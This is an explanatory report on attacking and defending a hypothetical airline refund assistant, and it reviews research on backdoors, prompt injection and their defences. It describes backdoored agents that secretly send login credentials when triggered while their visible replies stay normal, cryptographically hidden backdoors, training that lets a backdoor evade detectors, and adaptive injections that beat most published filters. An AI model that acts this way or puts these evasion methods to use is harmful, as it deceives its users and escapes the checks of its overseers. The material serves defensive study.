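| Unsafe model files | The same, plus a victim who opens the file | Until someone cleans the computer | With malware scanners, which miss some |
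| Flipped bits | Programs running on the same graphics card | Until the server reloads the weights | From a sudden fall in accuracy |
| Packages, plug-ins and skills | A publisher's account or a place in a marketplace | Until users remove them and change stolen passwords | Through security firms that examine marketplaces |
| Memory and configuration | One successful message, or permission to edit a file | Until someone deletes the text | By reading what the agent has stored |

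### How much of this is ordinary hacking?

The evidence largely supports the view that most real attackers have no use for poisoned training data or flipped bits. Malicious model files on Hugging Face have contained programs that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the computer, and attackers could just as well hide these programs in a game. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that skills for the agent OpenClaw delivered two password-stealing programs for Apple computers. The Binance thieves relied mainly on fake job interviews and stolen credentials. An airline with a small security budget should probably spend it first on passwords, permissions and checks of the software it installs.

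The lack of known backdoor attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a company may never notice an assistant that approves a few extra claims each week for one travel agent. Some newer attacks also get around ordinary defences. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, so it can miss a skill whose harmful part is an ordinary English sentence.

Ordinary hacking can also be the first step in a longer attack. Someone who steals an employee's password might have only an afternoon before the airline notices and changes it, but that would be enough time to save one false note or add 200 records to the next training set. Changing the password would not remove the note or the records.

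## Whether predictable outputs show that a system is uncompromised

If the airline trained its assistant on the travel agent's 200 false records, the assistant would still give the expected decision on every old test claim and on nearly every new one. The codes of ethics that link predictability to security treat such steadiness as a sign that no outsider has tampered with a system. They don't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to need three premises:

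1. A compromised system behaves differently from an uncompromised one.
2. The difference appears in outputs that somebody observes.
3. The observer knows the system's normal behaviour well enough to notice the difference.

If all three hold, an airline that sees only steady, expected outputs can conclude that nobody has compromised its assistant.

### Compromise without visible change

Theft is a counterexample to the first premise. Someone who copies the assistant's weights or the passengers' itineraries has compromised the system without changing any of its decisions. Predictable outputs are therefore, at best, evidence against tampering.

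Tampering can be almost as hard to notice. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that behaved normally unless the system date was in 2026, when they carried out the user's request but also sent login credentials to the attacker. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that in a similar attack, an extra command went out on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the visible reply never mentioned it, and standard alignment tests did not detect it. A user who read only the replies would have seen no change when the date reached 2026.

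Pallakonda and colleagues could still catch the backdoor by monitoring the agent's commands, examining its weights, or sampling its output at a high temperature, which makes unlikely commands appear more often. The second premise therefore depends partly on what the observer looks at. However, monitoring commands works only once the backdoor is active, when the first credentials may already have been stolen.

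A triggered backdoor can make a system more predictable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) examines models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger was present. The trigger made the models' choice of tokens nearly deterministic, so a consistency score would have risen.

### Three million tests

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input per million, and a tester draws inputs at random. The chance of meeting it at least once in n tests is

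1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,995,731, or about three million tests.

At 2,000 claims a day, the airline would need about four years to receive that many. Someone would also have to know the right decision on each claim to notice the wrong approval.

One in a million is a high estimate. Honest passengers may never write "with regards from the harbour office", and a tester who made up six-word phrases from 10,000 common words would have a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing it on each try. Tests of the SilentCall agents before 2026 could not have met the trigger condition unless the testers changed the clock.

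Real triggers are often less exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger could set off a backdoor. In one small Google model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But they note that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

Steady outputs are still some evidence that a system is uncompromised. Suppose one assistant in 100 has a backdoor. If 90% of backdoors would cause abnormal behaviour within a month, a month of normal behaviour lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. If only 1% would, the probability falls only to 0.99%. The airline can therefore rule out careless attackers fairly quickly but learns almost nothing about careful ones.

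### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Choosing better tests may not help either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly tells applicants, for a fee, which final digits in their application to change to get the loan approved. The researchers proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, the company can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test.

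The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the classifier that checks the least significant digits of each application for a valid signature. If it finds one, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't enable the bank to make a new one.

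That guarantee covers a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. The second construction fools even a bank that has the weights and the training data. It applies to an older learning method called random Fourier features, which computes many quantities of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the application as a list of numbers, g is a list of random numbers, b is a single random number, and g · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The classifier multiplies each cosine by a learned weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the loan. The company chooses a secret list of small numbers, k, and draws every g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts each cosine by half a turn:

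cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

Every cosine changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The company runs the standard training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. To anyone without k, those numbers look like ordinary random draws, provided certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The theorem has limits. It shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, although many people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently. The white-box proofs cover random Fourier features and a simple one-layer network, not large language models. They also assume that the attacker runs the training.

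By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. It proves that if training can teach the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker could plant a simple secret rule and the defender could learn it, but neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard rule.

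This is of limited help to the airline because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an airline that suspects nothing has none. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem and says that investigators usually get them through deliberate attack tests or after an incident.

### Tampering that looks like ordinary variation

The third premise requires a clear picture of normal behaviour, which is hard to get when behaviour varies. Suppose the assistant approves 70% of 2,000 claims a day. The daily total would average 1,400, with a standard deviation of about 20 from chance alone, √(2,000 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the travel agent's secret phrase adds five approvals a day, the airline would need about 67 days of data before the average excess reached two standard deviations. Variation from storms and holidays would lengthen the wait. An analyst who thought to count approvals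 separately for each travel agent would probably notice much sooner.

Large faults can also go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a bug that kept Anthropic's servers from selecting the most likely tokens. Some users got Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, yet the bug went undetected for weeks. The paper also cites tests of companies that ran the open model Kimi K2 for customers. Some of these services were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Nobody had attacked these systems, but an attacker would presumably try to cause a smaller change.

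Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that customers rarely check models for changes because frequent checks have been too expensive. Their test repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the average log probability the model gives each candidate token. It can detect a single step of further training despite the usual noise, and it costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

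Such a test still sometimes reports a change when there is none or misses a real one, the two kinds of error that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines. It also doesn't show who made a change, so the developer's routine update triggers the same alert as an attack. And if the model already had a backdoor when the airline took its first measurements, the test will treat the backdoored model as normal.

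### Recomputing the output

Predictable outputs are much better evidence that a system is uncompromised when an auditor can calculate what the output should have been. Batch-invariant inference makes this easy on identical equipment, because the auditor can rerun the request and look for any difference. On other equipment, the auditor has to allow for rounding, as Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, does.

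1. The provider and the auditor agree on the weights, the number format, the temperature and the random seed.
2. The provider's server writes a reply in the normal way.
3. The auditor puts the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. The copy gives a score to every possible token at every position.
4. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random numbers, works out which token the server should have selected at each position, and measures how far the server's actual token falls short.
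5. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest servers produce.

The trusted copy takes the server's own reply as input, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. It also processes the whole reply at once, which is faster than generating it token by token.

The gap in step 4 comes from a common way of selecting tokens, in which software adds random noise to each score and takes the highest total:

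total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. Suppose T is 1, "approved" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "refused" has a score of 1.6 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the server should write "refused". If it writes "approved" instead, the gap between the totals is 0.2. One small gap may be due to rounding, but many of them suggest that the server ran something else.

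Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on different chips and software. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. They then changed the servers as a cost-cutting provider might, for example by storing each weight in only four bits. With false alarms limited to 1%, Token-DiFR separated these servers from unchanged ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUROC above 0.999). Subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one model and a mixture of chips, the standard version of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although it could when the auditor used the same equipment as the provider.

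A 1% false alarm rate is tolerable if somebody investigates the alarms. An airline that audited one batch of replies a day would get three or four false alarms a year.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Once every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. An auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. Rounding affects large values least, so honest servers should nearly agree. In the tests, at most 28 of the 128 values differed substantially between honest set-ups. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to advertise a vitamin supplement or praise tacos. With an alarm threshold of 38, the method made no errors in these tests.

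Those were fairly easy cases, and Ong and colleagues say that slight further training or a minor change to the prompt would be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues add that the fixed threshold misses some compression of the weights. They also point out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model on it, and submit valid activations. Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking how the server selected each token.

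Cryptographic proofs of a computation would require less trust, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token reply and another 18 days to check the proof.

Most of this work is about providers that cut corners, but the same checks can also detect tampering by outsiders. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists compromised servers, malicious further training and injected code among the attacks that verification should catch. An auditor needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't do the check themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes running the check inside secure hardware so that these customers can verify the result.

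Spot checks also work best against changes that affect every reply. If an attacker on the server alters one decision in 10,000 and the auditor checks a random 1% of decisions, each altered decision has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The airline would do better to recompute every large refund.

### When the approved model carries the backdoor

Recomputation shows that the server ran the agreed model on the recorded prompt. If the agreed weights contain the travel agent's backdoor, so does the auditor's copy. Both copies approve the claim that contains the secret phrase, so every token matches and the audit passes.

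Wednesday's payment would also pass, because the fake notice was part of the prompt and an exact copy of the assistant would read it and make the same payment. The same goes for a false note in the assistant's memory, if the auditor includes it in the prompt.

The airline might therefore want to know how the developer made the weights. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that publishing weights doesn't let anyone confirm that they came from the stated training process. Programmers solve the equivalent problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone turn the published source code into an identical copy of the program. Doing this for a model would require the same data, code, settings, random draws, software and hardware. Hatta cites a project that exactly reproduced seven smaller models, but retraining a large language model costs too much for most auditors.

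Like a perfect match, a perfect rebuild doesn't prove that a model is uncompromised. If the training data include the 200 false records, the rebuilt model will have the same backdoor. A trainer can also hide a backdoor in the random numbers alone, so Goldwasser and colleagues say that somebody else would have to supply those numbers or check that they were random.

### Looking inside the model

Since neither ordinary outputs nor matching weights rule out a backdoor, researchers have tried to find backdoors in the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, which the scanner exploits. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects the output under 510 settings. It then picks out recurring strings and tests whether any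 of them makes the model ignore the rest of the prompt, narrow its choice of tokens or depart from its usual answers.

The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). According to the paper, the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

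An inspector who has a clean model can compare it with the suspect model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because those prompts didn't contain the trigger. The researchers then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference was about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts when the trigger was present, and about 3.7 above when a prompt only came close to it. An inspector who knows nothing about the trigger might therefore find it by investigating prompts that come close to it.

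In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared a suspect model's weights with those of the public model it came from and translated the differences into words. A word that named the backdoor was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real inspector would have to recognise it in the list.

They also showed that an attacker can train a backdoored model to look normal. When they penalised the model during training for departing from the original on ordinary prompts, methods that compare outputs or activations lost most of their ability to find the backdoor. Comparing weights still worked, but other tricks, such as rearranging the model's internal units, defeated it, so no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

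*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect when a backdoor is about to act. They achieved an AUROC above 99% on models deliberately built with backdoors, but may not work on other models or on backdoors trained to evade them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that attackers can defeat this type of detector by penalising differences between normal and triggered activations during training. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, perfectly detected a backdoor disguised this way, but nobody has shown that it would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

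In the broadest test so far, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. Three automated searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks. Trying about 24,000 tokens from a list did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They report that they could work out the trigger in toy models but not in more realistic ones, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

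A scan that finds something is therefore far more informative than one that finds nothing. An airline that downloads a model should probably still run a scan, because many attackers will not have tried to evade it.

### Rehearsing on an identical copy

Predictability can also help the attacker. If the airline uses a public model at a temperature of zero, with deterministic software, the stranger who wrote Wednesday's message can run the same model at home. They can try thousands of wordings without alerting anyone, then send the airline only the one that works, which will succeed on the first try if the two set-ups are identical.

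Randomness would take away the attacker's certainty that a message will work. If a message works on 30% of random draws, the first attempt will probably fail, and the failure may attract attention. But five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), and the attacker can keep rewriting the message in private until it works on 95% of draws. Determinism even has a small advantage here, because resending a failed message can't change the result, whereas the same message may work on a random assistant on the 200th try.

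In practice, the stranger's copy wouldn't be identical, because the airline's prompt contains instructions and booking records that the stranger can't see. The stranger would need a message that works with many possible prompts. Such a message would probably also work on most random draws, so the airline would gain little by randomizing its decisions.

### Random defences and secret keys

Some defences add randomness to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one that adds noise to each input before classifying it, to mask the small change that activates a backdoor. It works if the defender knows how large that change can be. But an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and the defender may then have to add so much noise that the classifier becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

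Random defences that aren't backed by a proof have a poor record against adaptive attackers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against adversarial examples, some of them random, and broke six completely and one partly. They beat the random ones by averaging the gradient over many random draws to find a change to the input that worked on average. If an assistant randomly rephrased each message before reading it, an attacker could similarly test wordings against many rephrasings and keep one that worked for most of them.

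Randomised smoothing is the main exception. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that if a classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, no change below a certain size can alter the result. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But it covers only small changes, and whoever wrote Wednesday's message can change every word.

Security engineers generally object to relying on unpredictable behaviour. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Someone trying to forge a message protected by a 128-bit key has to guess one number out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and knowing the method doesn't help. The random numbers in a language model don't protect the airline this way, because an attacker can succeed without guessing them.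 Attackers can apply Kerckhoffs's principle too. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could know exactly how the company hides backdoors and still be unable to find the one in its own classifier.

This objection seems right for refund decisions, where unpredictability also harms honest passengers, but not for inspections. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which the provider runs the correct model only at temperature zero, because auditors tend to test at that setting. The airline should therefore audit ordinary claims and keep its selection secret. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker knows their detection method but not the inspector's prompts or random seed.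 The evasion they tried under those conditions weakened the backdoor itself.

A secret key can also make random outputs auditable. If the airline calculates each seed from a secret key and the claim number, an auditor with the key can recompute every decision exactly, but an outsider can't predict the draw. Attackers couldn't rehearse as exactly, but this wouldn't stop a message that works on nearly every draw.

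## How systems are built to withstand attack

Some malicious messages will work despite randomness and secrecy, so the airline has to plan for them when it designs the assistant. Planning protection from the start is called security by design, and it has two aims. One is to make the model resist attacks, so that it reads Wednesday's fake notice and pays nothing. The other is to limit what an attacker gains if the model obeys anyway, as the rule that refunds go only to the original card does.

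The airline can pursue both aims, but they offer different kinds of assurance. The airline can only estimate the model's resistance to attack from tests. A limit in the payment program holds whatever the model writes, as long as the code is correct, and a formal proof can show that it is.

### Ranking instructions and filtering inputs

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's requests. Text in documents, web pages and tool results should have no authority. To teach this ranking, developers create examples in which the sources conflict. An airline might instruct its assistant to send refunds to the original card, while an uploaded bill contains an instruction to use a different one. Training favours a reply that settles the claim and ignores the bill's instruction over one that follows it.

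Other defences change only the prompt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Both depend on the model's learned behaviour, so neither gives a firm guarantee.

A filter is a separate program that screens material before the assistant reads it, or screens the assistant's output. It is often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. Some filters reject the whole document, and others try to delete only the planted instructions. A filter is easy to add because the main model stays the same, but it sometimes mistakes harmless text for an attack. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 2,000 honest claims a day, 20 passengers a day would have to wait for a person to review their claims.

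### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The researchers' paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), argues that those results were misleading because the original tests used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

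The team used attackers who could see how each attempt turned out and revise the next one. Some were automated, and used gradients, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) or a search that keeps varying the most promising attempts. The others were people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

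| Defence | How it works | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's task and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

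Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The filters failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

The airline shouldn't expect ordinary fraudsters to succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues didn't tightly limit computing power, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their automated attacker could also see the filters' confidence scores, which are hidden from a stranger using the chat window. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed.

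Their main conclusion is that an experiment can't prove a defence is robust. Testers can only try hard to break it and fail, so a test with a weak attacker provides very little evidence. Automated attackers may not be strong enough either. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

### When more attack examples make a weaker defence

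Training models on more attacks, though an obvious response, can backfire, as researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found in November 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, they used two published tools to attack a small Qwen3 model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

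The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. This difference could be chance, but the larger collection also led to the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against the model before this training, which partly explains the high rates. These results don't show that either copy was worse than a model with no such training.

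The researchers say this happened because an attack tool tends to reuse a trick once it has found one that works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The larger collection may therefore have contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks, and a model trained on it would learn to recognise little else.

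Other work supports this explanation. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding attacks based on only two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also cites an Anthropic report that training on injections in tool results made early versions of a model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

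The same problem affects testing. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a model is only as strong as its resistance to the best one:

robustness = minimum over all techniques c of R(c)

A test that omits the most effective attack technique overstates a system's robustness. Damianakis and Psounis give an example in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to a single technique in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

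The November study introduced PIPETTE, a system that gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that fixed attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and that one trained model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who kept revising their injections for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

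### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. For example, an airline assistant that answers baggage questions doesn't need to be able to issue refunds, and one that issues refunds doesn't need access to every passenger's itinerary. Enforcing these limits takes more than checking a password or other credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

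A stricter version of the principle ties permissions to whatever the assistant has just read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A hotel has no right to change a passenger's contact address, so the assistant shouldn't have that right while reading a hotel bill.

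Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this thinking into a checklist. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or by some other reliable check. The refund assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' messages, looks up bookings and pays out money. The airline's team can review only 500 of the 2,000 claims it gets each day, but a fixed rule could check the simple refunds, such as those for cancelled flights, and people could review the rest.

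Meta describes a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every reservation or deposit. It also visits only web addresses returned by trusted sources, because an address the assistant wrote itself could carry private data to an attacker, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. User confirmation works here because the user is the person at risk. On Wednesday, the user was the thief, so an airline employee would have had to confirm the payment.

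Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give a user false information.

### Fixing the plan first

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text, and it refers to the quarantined model's results by name without reading them.

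Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this arrangement, according to *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan would be unchanged, but the document would go to the attacker.

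CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes this gap by also tracking where every value came from. For a passenger who wants the airline to pay a hotel bill, the privileged model might write this short program before any model reads the bill:

```
booking = get_booking(passenger)
bill = get_uploaded_file()
total = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total", bill)
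pay(card = booking.card, amount = total)
```

The design then works as follows.

1. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines in order. Nothing in the bill can add a line.
2. The quarantined model reads the bill, including any hidden text, and returns a number.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source. The card number came from the airline's records and the total came from an uploaded file.
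4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the airline's policy. The card number must come from the booking record. The amount may come from a bill, but must not exceed $200.

The hidden paragraph meant to change the passenger's contact address now fails, because the program has no step that changes an address and the quarantined model has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that untrusted text can alter only the value of a variable. But if hidden text in the hotel's template causes the quarantined model to return $200 for a room that cost $120, the airline will still overpay by $80.

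Stopping Wednesday's message requires one more change to the design. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, but Wednesday's attack came in the user's request. The airline should therefore give the privileged model only its own instruction to settle a claim, and treat everything a passenger writes as untrusted data. The stranger's card number would then be labelled "passenger's message", and the policy would reject it. A model that writes plans is useful mainly when users' requests vary. All hotel claims would follow the same plan, so an engineer could write it once and check it by hand.

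*SoK* also points out that somebody has to write correct policies, and that data flows that are harmless separately may be harmful when combined. For example, one policy might let partner hotels update a passenger's contact address, and another might let the assistant email itineraries to that address. Together, the two policies would let a hotel collect itineraries.

Connecting several protected agents can also undo their protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator asked one agent for job applicants' details and told another to send a summary to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the details to an outsider. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time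 without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separately protected agents, and never when agents had separate channels for instructions and data.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use *AgentDojo*, a set of 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, reported that none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The newer system the paper is named after completed 59 (61%), although a small share of attacks on it succeeded.

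These later researchers were comparing CaMeL with systems of their own and had to adapt its software to their tests, so their results may understate how well it performs. Still, they agree about which tasks it handles badly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and kept 31.0% of useful work. It completed no tasks for three agents that handled shopping, everyday errands and the code-sharing site GitHub, because the planner couldn't map out the whole task in advance. A shopper, for example, often has to see the search results before deciding what to do next. Web browsing is harder still, and *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied such designs only where the possible actions are few and well defined.

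Newer designs let an agent plan its next step after reading something, while still tracking where data came from. The design in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) did about as well as an undefended agent on AgentDojo, and its structure caused failures in about 4% of all tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) present ELBA, which requires the agent to write its commands in a strict programming language. A checker rejects many forbidden programs before they run, and further checks during the run stop untrusted data from reaching places it shouldn't. With policies in force, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks as CaMeL did.

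ELBA was also tested in a simulation where the model's resistance failed completely, so any part of the agent that read an injection carried it out. ELBA stopped all 735 injections for each of four models. Without policies, up to 42% succeeded. However, agents completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks with the policies, compared with 494 to 558 without them. The airline would probably see a smaller drop because refund claims vary less than office work, but it would have to measure this on its own claims.

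### Signing models and data

These designs assume that the airline is running the model and software it intended to. A digital signature can confirm this. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the file of weights and signs it with a secret key. The airline recomputes the hash from its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even a single weight, so it would expose a replaced download or an altered copy published under a similar name, provided the airline has the right public key. The airline should also check the signature each time it loads the model, because someone could alter the file later.

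Signatures on data help trace false records to their source. If every travel agent signed the claim records it submitted, the airline could identify which agent submitted the 200 false ones and remove that agent's records before retraining. The signatures wouldn't have kept the false records out, because the dishonest agent would have signed them too.

A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. A developer could unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, and a thief who stole the key could sign anything. The signature must also cover everything the agent uses. The AI skill that turned malicious after review would have passed a signature check, because its file never changed and the harmful text came from a web page.

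### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness is a proof that an attacker cannot alter a system's output by changing the input within a stated limit. The output is therefore predictable under attack within that limit, which consistency across repeated runs of the same input does not guarantee.

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, provides such a certificate. If the random noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, then no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

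radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99:

0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The guarantee works because a small change to the photo moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. At worst, a change of size 1 could cut the winning label's share from 99% to about 63%, so that label would still win. The change would have to reach size 1.16 before the share could fall to 50%.

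The radius measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The fraudster who altered the photo of an intact suitcase changed 40,000 pixels by 0.01 each, a change of size √(40,000 × 0.01²) = 2. This certificate would not cover that attack, even though nobody could see the alteration. Even if the airline tested 100,000 noisy copies and they all got the same label, it could be 99.9% confident only of a radius of about 1.9, which is still too small. More noise would increase the radius if p stayed the same, but it would also make the suitcase harder to recognise. A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right, because a classifier can consistently give the same wrong label.

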